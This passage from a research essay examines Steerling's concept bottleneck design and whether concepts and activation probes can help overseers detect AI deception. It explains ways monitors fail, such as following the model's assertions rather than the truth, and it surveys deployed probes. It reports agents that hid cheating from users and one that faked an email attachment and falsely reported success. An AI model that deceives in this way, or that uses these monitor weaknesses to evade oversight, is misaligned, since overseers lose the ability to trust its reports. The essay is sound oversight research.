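Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if its variables help compute the output, its contributions predict the effect of changing those variables, and training has prepared the model for such changes. It is semantically faithful if the variables are described accurately and the concepts account for enough of the output. They classify leakage, such as the gender information hidden in their "sports" feature, as a failure of semantic but not causal faithfulness.

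One of their steering experiments shows that a concept can affect words unrelated to its name. To suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing", they subtracted its contribution from the score of every word. This lowered the scores of words about publishing, but it also raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which the concept had been lowering. The exact account of the concept's contributions had included these negative ones, but nobody would have guessed them from the name. The researchers now subtract only the positive contributions.

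### Learning concepts from whole passages

Guide Labs got its labels from a pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, the researchers grouped the tags into concepts, and the same model named the concepts. The researchers then trained a smaller model to label the full training text. Most concepts are topics, but some describe tone or references to demographic groups. The labels are rough. On new passages, a judge model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means "moderately present".

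Each label applies to a passage of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, without marking which words express the concept. The loss therefore combines a concept's activations $k_{c,t}$ over the passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}\,(1 - k_{c,t})$$

It then compares this probability with the label $y_c$, which is 1 if the annotator assigned the concept and 0 otherwise:

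$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\Big[y_c \log k_c^{\text{chunk}} + (1-y_c)\log\big(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\big)\Big]$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for example, the combined probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.838$.

The product includes only masked tokens, which the model still has to fill in. A known concept is therefore trained to describe the passage the model is writing, based on the visible context. "This passage will be about sports" would be a more accurate name than "sports". Sparse autoencoder features near the end of a network often come to describe the coming output too, but here the training loss directly encourages this.

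### What word prediction adds to a concept

The concept loss is only one part of the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{indep}}$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ measures errors on the masked words, and the last two terms train the unknown head. Errors on the answer can change the concept values, as in a jointly trained bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues warn that the word loss can push activations to encode information beyond their labels.

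There is a lot of such information to encode, because a choice among Steerling's 100,281 tokens can involve up to 16.6 bits and the concept labels are the same at every position in a passage. The labels can help predict which words are likely to appear in the passage but not where each one goes, so they are a very incomplete concept set for predicting words.

The passage-level loss also allows activations to carry this information. Suppose "sports" is a correct label and one token already has an activation of 0.99. The concept loss for "sports" is 0.008 if two other tokens have activations of 0.1, and 0.0001 if they have activations of 0.9. This difference is negligible, so those activations can vary with the next word while barely changing the loss. This applies only to concepts that are present, because the loss penalises every activation of an absent one. Some variation is legitimate,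 since "goal" expresses sports better than "the" does, but the loss can't distinguish it from variation that merely encodes the next word.

The residual reduces the pressure on named concepts to encode information about words. When it is complete, $\bar h$ equals $h$ whatever the concept activations are, so changing them can't improve the predicted words. But training randomly removes parts of the residual to stop the model from relying on it, and the concepts then have to make up for what is missing. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues raised the removal rate from 10% to 30% so that the concepts would contribute more to each prediction. This also increases the pressure to put information about words into named concepts.

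### Feeding in the true concepts

The main defence is teacher forcing. With probability $\alpha$, training replaces the model's concept activations with the labels before the model predicts the words. At $\alpha = 1$, this resembles the independent training of Koh and colleagues, and the word loss can't reshape the activations. Madsen and colleagues didn't keep $\alpha$ at 1 because the finished model has no labels and must work with its own predictions. During the main run on 1.2 trillion tokens, $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and stayed there.

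They chose this floor after a test on a smaller model. A measure called known concept alignment rose to about 3.7 out of 5 with a floor of 0.5, but stalled near 2.6 with a floor of 0. The model's general abilities were about the same in both cases.

The measure can't detect leakage in the activations because it doesn't use them. It lists the words whose scores a concept's direction $K_c$ raises most, and has a language model rate how well they match the concept's name. Teacher forcing probably scores higher because feeding in a true label makes the word loss train $K_c$ on passages about that concept, so $K_c$ learns to promote their vocabulary. The test therefore supports teacher forcing as a way to get sensible output directions, but it doesn't show whether teacher forcing keeps extra information out of the activations.

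The protection was also temporary. Guide Labs lowered $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0 during mid-training, a further run on 150 billion tokens, and kept it at 0 while the model learned to follow instructions. Steerling finished its training using only its own concept predictions, with the word loss still active.

### Four metrics and what they miss

Madsen and colleagues track four measures of interpretability.

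| Metric | After main training | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

The concept loss is weaker evidence that Steerling detects its concepts than it looks, because it averages over 33,732 concepts and almost all of them are absent from any given passage. In the test of the annotator, passages had about eight concepts each. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The AUROC of 0.962 that Guide Labs reported on new text is better evidence. Neither the loss nor the AUROC measures what else the activations contain.

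Concept contribution is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual:

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

In the "goal" example, the metric is $5.3/7 = 0.76$, although the only named concept supplies just 1.8 of the 7 points. The formula counts unknown concepts in full, so a model could score 1.0 without using any named concept. In one of the smaller tests, giving the unknown concepts a larger matrix raised the metric from about 0.80 to 0.90 but left alignment unchanged.

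Large contributions that cancel each other also inflate the metric. If known concepts add 50 to a score, unknown concepts subtract 49, and the residual adds 6, the metric is 0.94 even though the concepts together account for only 1 of the 7 points.

People can name unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode. Because these names are added later, they can be wrong in the same ways as the names of sparse autoencoder features.

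The alignment score tests only how a feature relates to the model's output. A feature that became active whenever Steerling was about to write a sports word could score 5 under the name "sports", whatever the prompt was about. In "The home side won the match by three goals to", with the next word masked, the topic is sports but the missing word is a number. An activation that tracked the topic would stay high at that position and one that tracked sports vocabulary would drop, but both would get the same alignment score.

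Mistral-Small judges this metric, and it also tagged the passages and named the concepts for Atlas, so how it applies a name affects both the labels and the scores. A study offers some reassurance. Human annotators saw words that are unusually common in passages with a given label and rated how well different names fitted. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The comparison covered 34 concepts and tested only the labels in the training text, not whether the variables inside Steerling match those names.

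The independence loss measures how strongly the known and unknown parts vary together:

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(N-1)}\,\big\|\Psi^\top \Phi\big\|_F^2$$

$\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the known and unknown parts at $N$ masked positions, each minus its average, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The penalty captures only linear relationships, which is reasonable for contributions that add up. During training, it changes only the unknown head. If "sports" already contains information about gender, the penalty discourages the unknown concepts from repeating that information but does not remove it from "sports". The penalty can therefore be low even when leakage is heavy.

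All four metrics improved with training compute in a series of smaller models, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability improves with scale. They have shown this for detection, linear separation, contribution and output vocabulary, but not for leakage, which none of the four metrics measures. Their forecasts for the full model were less consistent than the trend suggests. For the independence loss, a fit to total compute predicted 2.16, while a fit that treated model size and amount of text separately predicted 0.62. The measured value was 1.55, which is better than the first forecast but worse than the second, which had fitted the smaller models more closely.

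### When the two heads began to overlap

The independence loss stayed low for about the first two thirds of the main run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. The known and unknown heads had begun to encode overlapping information, which makes it harder to tell which head a prediction depends on.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two training schedules. The share of masked tokens was increasing towards 80%, which left the model little context, and teacher forcing was declining, which made the model rely more on its own concept predictions. They identified these causes by plotting the schedules against the metric, without a controlled comparison. Teacher forcing of the known concepts fits the timing poorly, because it had reached its minimum by the middle of the run, well before the rise. The heavier masking and the continuing decline in teacher forcing for the unknown head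 fit better.

In mid-training, the researchers returned to an even spread of masking rates and added a second penalty, which also keeps the residual separate from the known concepts. The independence loss fell by 19%, then rose to 2.863 during instruction training, above its earlier peak. The researchers suggest that an assistant's answers may involve quite different concepts from the user's messages, but did not test this.

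### Keeping an unnamed path

The residual was added after *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which described a design with only known and unknown concepts, so every prediction had to go through them. In tests on a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues found that removing the residual raised concept contribution to 1.0, as it must, but made the model clearly worse. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. They kept the residual because they didn't know how much the drop in performance would grow in a larger model.

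The finished model seems to depend less on the residual. Guide Labs found that dropping it after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since random parts of the residual were removed throughout training, which trained the model to work without them. Dropping the residual still leaves about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, so the result doesn't show that the named ones are enough.

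### Steering before and after mid-training

If a concept's direction represents what its name suggests, adding it to the model's internal state $h$ should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts. They added each concept's direction to $h$ in several layers before the concept layer, and a judge model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is high only if both are high.

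| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but considerably reduced quality. The known head detects a concept through the activation $k_c$, and the direction $K_c$, trained under the same name, expresses it. For about a third of the concepts, $k_c$ stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added $K_c$.

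Mid-training therefore included four short phases that taught the model to respond. The researchers labelled about 400 million tokens individually, added a concept's direction at the tokens that express it, and used two further losses, averaged over those positions:

$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\log k_{c,t}, \qquad L_{\text{express}} = -\log \sum_{y \in T_c} p_t(y)$$

The first is low when the concept's activation is high, and the second is low when the model gives most of its probability $p_t$ to $T_c$, the set of words that are unusually common in passages about the concept.

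Steering improved, and a shorter comparison on 10 billion tokens suggests that the phases account for more than half of the overall gain, as measured by the harmonic mean of the concept and quality ratings. Mid-training without the phases raised the concept rating from 1.072 to 1.208 but left quality almost unchanged, at 0.989. Adding them raised the concept rating slightly, to 1.244, and quality to 1.139, which increased the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189. The full model's harmonic mean of 1.148 is still slightly below what a plain prompt achieved before mid-training.

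The express loss also affects what the concepts mean, because it rewards the "sports" direction for promoting sports vocabulary. The alignment judge checks for the same thing. Madsen and colleagues had presented alignment as a property that no training loss targets directly, but that stopped being true at mid-training. The alignment score barely changed afterwards, so the overlap hardly inflated it, but good steering and good alignment are no longer independent evidence that a concept's name is right.

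Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes correcting harmful outputs by finding and suppressing the concepts that contributed most to them. An output-side feature may be adequate for this. If a concept promotes words about explosives, turning it down will make those words less likely, even if its activation also encodes something else.

### Did earlier models test for leakage?

Concept bottleneck language models existed before Steerling, with far fewer concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B and tested whether setting individual concept neurons to high values changed the text accordingly. Without an adversarial part of the training, this steering worked little better than chance, so having a neuron for a concept on the path to the output doesn't guarantee control over that concept. The test only measures control, and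 a neuron that steers well can still carry extra information.

Shani (2026) argues in *From Found to Designed* that building concepts into a model's architecture does not settle whether the model represents them or has only learned something correlated with the training signal. There is also no shared benchmark for comparing such designs.

The usual test for leakage in a bottleneck is hard to apply to Steerling. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, but exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that limit. Steerling has two side channels, the unknown concepts and the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga instead treats a bypass as a direct route for leakage. By that definition Steerling leaks openly, and the more worrying question is how much information it also leaks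 through named concepts whose names don't describe that information.

One could test this with the individually labelled tokens from mid-training, by taking tokens with the same label for "sports" and checking whether the activation of "sports" still helps predict the next word. Some differences in activation would be legitimate, because one word can be more about sports than another. A stricter test, borrowing from the LEAK score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, would start with the concepts least related to the word.

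## What can an overseer learn from concepts that track the output?

A concept in Steerling may describe the passage the model is about to write better than it describes the passage so far. This hardly matters for steering, but an overseer reads concepts because the output might be misleading. A model can make a claim it has evidence against, or report a task as finished when it isn't, and the overseer hopes that a feature named "this statement is true" will reveal such cases.

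For this to work, the feature must be able to differ from the output. Suppose an overseer has already read the output, and the output fixes the feature's value. The overseer could then have worked out the value without looking inside the model, so looking inside adds nothing. Conditional mutual information, the quantity that Makonnen and colleagues use to measure leakage, states this exactly. Let $T$ be whether the statement is true, $F$ the feature, and $O$ everything the overseer has already seen. Then

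$$I(T; F \mid O) = H(F \mid O) - H(F \mid O, T) \le H(F \mid O)$$

The bound on the right is the uncertainty about the feature that remains after reading the output. If the output determines the feature, the bound is zero, so the feature adds no information about the truth. If the output leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the feature, the feature can add at most 0.1 bits of information about the truth.

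Leakage scores ask what a feature contains beyond its true concept. An overseer needs to know what it contains beyond the output.

### Fifty convincing falsehoods

Suppose a model asserts 1,000 statements, of which 950 are true and 50 are false but convincing, with no sign of the error in the text. The overseer's "truth" monitor tracks what the model asserts, so it marks all 1,000 as true. It is right 95% of the time but misses all 50 falsehoods.

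The truth of a random statement from this collection has 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the monitor removes none of it. A less accurate monitor can be far more useful. For example, a monitor that flags 130 statements, 40 of them false, makes 100 mistakes (90 false alarms and 10 misses), so its accuracy is only 90%. But it removes 0.09 bits of uncertainty, and an overseer who checks the flagged statements will find 40 of the 50 falsehoods.

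The developer may well have tested the first monitor and found nothing wrong. Suppose the test used 1,000 statements, half true and half false, and the model honestly endorsed all the true ones and rejected all the false ones.

| Monitor | Accuracy on the honest test | Accuracy on the later statements | Falsehoods caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth | 100% | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| Follows the assertion | 100% | 95% | 0 of 50 |

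On the honest test, the assertion always matches the truth, so no number of honest examples can distinguish the two monitors. The truth probes in the ally and rival game failed for the same reason.

Testing on a sample of the later statements helps only if someone can label them correctly. If the 50 falsehoods also convince the person labeling the sample, that person will mark them as true. The monitor that follows the assertion will then score 100% and the one that follows the truth 95%, so a developer who keeps the monitor with the higher score will keep the output detector.

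### Two reporters with the same loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. For each possible sequence of actions, the system predicts what a camera will show, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system has to account for the tampering, so it must represent the tampering somewhere even though the video doesn't show it.

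The developers could add a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on scenes simple enough that people can be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, and would report a theft that the camera missed. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

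Both reporters are right about every training scene, so they have the same loss. If the people labeling the scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

The human simulator follows a person's belief about the output, so it isn't quite an output detector. With the 50 falsehoods the two match, because a person believes everything the model asserts. Either way, the human simulator gives the overseer no new information, because its answer depends only on the video and the actions, which the overseer already has.

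Requiring that the answers depend on the predictor's internal state is not enough to exclude it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to that state, and gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible given the video. In the equation above, $H(F \mid O)$ is then large, but $H(F \mid O, T)$ is just as large, so the information is still zero. An overseer therefore has to show that the feature varies with the truth while the output stays the same, not only that it varies.

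Adding examples in which the truth conflicts with the expected answer improved the truth probes, but researchers can build such examples only where they know the truth. Nobody knows it in the vault's hardest cases, so an overseer would have to hope that a probe fitted to checkable cases also works on those. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer some support for this hope. They trained their probes mainly on falsehoods that the transcript contradicts, and the probes also detected many that nobody could recognise without further knowledge about the model. But the researchers still knew the answer in these cases, usually because they had trained the hidden goal into the model.

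### Concepts unrelated to the task

Anomalous concept detection would avoid the need for a truth probe. The overseer lists the concepts active while a model works and looks for any that don't fit the task. For example, features for "disabling the audit log" would be suspicious in an assistant asked to tidy a spreadsheet. The proposal assumes that a model can't reason about a hidden aim without representing the concepts involved, and that it has little reason to represent them otherwise.

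This method would fail if the features followed the output. If the assistant produces an ordinary spreadsheet and the assistant's features describe only the coming text, the list will contain only ordinary spreadsheet concepts. The overseer should therefore avoid the last layers, where many sparse autoencoder features relate to the next word.

In earlier layers, a system prompt that mentions the audit log can activate the same features even when the model has no plan to disable the log. A model may represent biological weapons because it is helping to prevent biological attacks. A person or another model has to judge which concepts are relevant, which may be hard. The method would also miss a hidden aim that has no feature of its own, because a network can follow a rule through the combined effect of many weights even if no single direction represents the rule.

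Researchers could try the method on a harmless secret. They could instruct a chat model to end every answer with a fact about an animal, ask it what causes rainbows, and record when animal features become active. Activity several sentences before the fact would suggest that the model had prepared it. If the features became active only just before an animal's name, such as "butterfly", they could be only detectors of the next word. The researchers would also have to rule out that the word "animal" in the instruction had activated the features.

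### When tracking the output is harmless or useful

The information argument applies in full only when the output fully determines a feature, and real collapse is usually partial. Suppose the truth monitor scores all 1,000 statements above 0.5, and so still marks them all as true, but 30 of the 50 falsehoods score below 0.95, compared with only 50 of the 950 true statements. The monitor's verdicts are as useless as before, but an overseer who checks the 80 lowest-scoring statements will find 30 falsehoods. The differences in score carry about 0.07 bits of information per statement, which an overseer who looked only at the verdicts would miss.

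Activations can contain such information in practice. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested identical denials, one of them a lie, and the probe told them apart almost perfectly, although a reader of the text could do little better than guess.

Taken literally, one theorem seems to imply that an overseer can never learn anything new from a probe. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed network calculates its activations $A$ from the text it receives, so $I(T; A \mid O) = 0$ for someone who has all of that text, whatever the activations represent.

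The theorem doesn't cover the two denials, because they came from models with different weights, and the same text determines the activations only for someone who knows which weights produced them. The theorem also assumes an observer who can calculate anything that follows from the text, including everything the network itself calculates. Real overseers can't do this, and Gao accepts that a probe can do better than a particular reader of the text. He compared monitors that used only the visible text with monitors that also used activations, setting thresholds to allow at most 5% false alarms.

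| What the monitor had to detect | Caught from text alone | Caught from text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes request | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| A coming refusal | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| An agent about to obey instructions planted in a tool's result | 5.3% | 2.6% |

The first row shows the largest gain, but its text monitor was a simple word-based classifier, while the other two also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. A probe will look more valuable when it is compared with a weak text monitor. In the last row, the figures represent two cases and one case out of 38, so the activations gave no useful gain.

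How much an overseer learns depends just as much on what they have already seen. *AgentDecept* replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted its falsification probe to that model's activations. The probe therefore can't have detected information that was in Gemini's activations but not in the transcript. It is still useful to a user who sees only the agent's final report, because the transcript also contains the tool results that contradict the report. An overseer with the whole transcript already has this information, so the probe gives them only a quick way to search it.

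Another exception is an answer that is still being written. Its first three words don't determine the value of a feature that predicts the rest, so the feature can give an overseer information that the text doesn't yet contain. In Gao's test of refusals, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B predicted before the first word whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.899 from the text of the request. A feature for "about to write attack code" is an output detector by design, and a developer could use it to stop the answer before anyone reads it. This advantage disappears once the answer is complete, and it helps little with the 50 falsehoods, because knowing in advance that the model will say something convincing doesn't show that it is false.

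The information argument doesn't apply to a misnamed feature that follows the correct label instead of the output. For example, the model might wrongly recommend surgery alone for the patient with a low-grade tumour that has spread. If the "grade" score follows the label, it stays high, and the overseer sees a high grade next to a mild treatment. This mismatch gives the overseer good reason to recheck the recommendation, even though the tumour is actually low-grade. In a bottleneck such mismatches should be rare, because the final stage calculates its recommendation from the same scores.

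### How developers use probes today

A monitor meant to find harmful content should follow the text. Most of the deployed probes that developers have described are of this kind. Much of their appeal is that they add little computation, because the monitored model has already calculated its activations and only the probe itself has to be run.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble ordinary security work. The probes read only the user's input. The researchers compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read the same prompts. In the overall error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

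| Monitor | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reader | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| The researchers' chosen probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token, and a short harmful request barely changes the average across several hundred thousand tokens. The chosen probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Its overall error is close to the language model's, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it misses twice as many disguised attacks.

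Kramár and colleagues also combined the two monitors. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic has built a similar system against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate text classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, and it needed less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier.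 The probe and the text classifier appeared to pick up partly different signals, so the activations seem to have added information that this text classifier had missed. The research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies now deploy such probe-first systems.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers on the activations of its two larger GPT-5.6 models can stop an unsafe answer on sensitive subjects while the model is still writing it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes further safeguards for its next model, which build on the same activation classifiers for cyber abuse. To detect unauthorised actions by the model itself, however, OpenAI relies on classifiers that check the model's written reasoning and actions.

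So an output detector is good enough for most of the published uses. These uses provide little evidence about whether a concept can reveal what a model leaves out. The GPT-5.6 system card describes one such omission. The UK AI Security Institute gave the largest model machine learning tasks with impossibly high targets. In its reasoning, the model described some of its strategies as cheating, but it often played them down or left them out in messages to the user. Monitors that read the reasoning remained effective in the institute's tests, while those that saw only actions were much less reliable. A feature that tracked the message to the user would have the same omissions.

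### What to ask for before relying on a concept

Gao proposes that anyone using an activation monitor as an alarm should settle eight points in advance: what property to detect, what information a reader of the text would have, which cases count as the same case, when to read the monitor, what unit an alarm applies to, which text monitor the activation monitor must outperform, how to set the threshold, and what burden monitoring and interruptions impose. None of the four monitors he audited met his conditions for a valid alarm. An overseer who uses a concept less formally still needs evidence on most of these points.

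The most direct evidence of a concept's value comes from comparing how well the same overseer does with and without it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work that measures probes this way and calls the gain a "black-to-white boost". It also reports that internal access has helped less than hoped when the transcript already settles the answer. In a comparison of seven kinds of lie, every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal. The overseer should therefore ask for separate results on cases the transcript settles and cases it doesn't, because an average over both can hide failure where the concept matters most.

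A random test set will contain few convincing falsehoods. A sample of 100 from the 1,000 statements would include about five, and a monitor that missed only those would still score about 95%. Testers have to collect such cases deliberately and base the labels on something other than the model's account or their own impression of that account. *AgentDecept* uses execution records. In one of its tasks, an agent has to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user that the attachment was unreadable. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task, and only the record shows that its report was false. Such labels establish what happened, but not whether the agent intended to mislead.

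The source of the training examples also matters. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that probe training data are almost always synthetic, because labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts that developers most want to monitor. A probe that does well on synthetic examples of deception still needs at least some testing on real ones.

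For an alarm, the overseer should ask how many independent harmless cases the developer used to set the threshold. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among $m$ harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed that threshold, the chance that none of the $m$ did is less than $0.95^m$. Since $0.95^m$ first drops below 5% at $m = 59$, the developer needs 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. Being equally confident that the rate is at most 1% requires 299 cases. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 were available, so he set no threshold.

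Even with enough cases to set a threshold, the false-alarm rate in use can still differ from the intended one. For the agents with planted instructions, a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% on the test tasks. Another probe in that experiment had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases at the threshold for 5% false alarms.

The evidence must also come from the current version of the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) fitted probes to two models, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of routine update. The performance of the probe for private information dropped sharply in 57.1% of the cases examined. Training a model against a monitor can also change what the monitor reads. An overseer should therefore ask for new tests after every update, and for the date of the last one.

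An overseer who plans to correct a concept as well as read it should also check how the model's decisions changed after accurate corrections, including partial ones.
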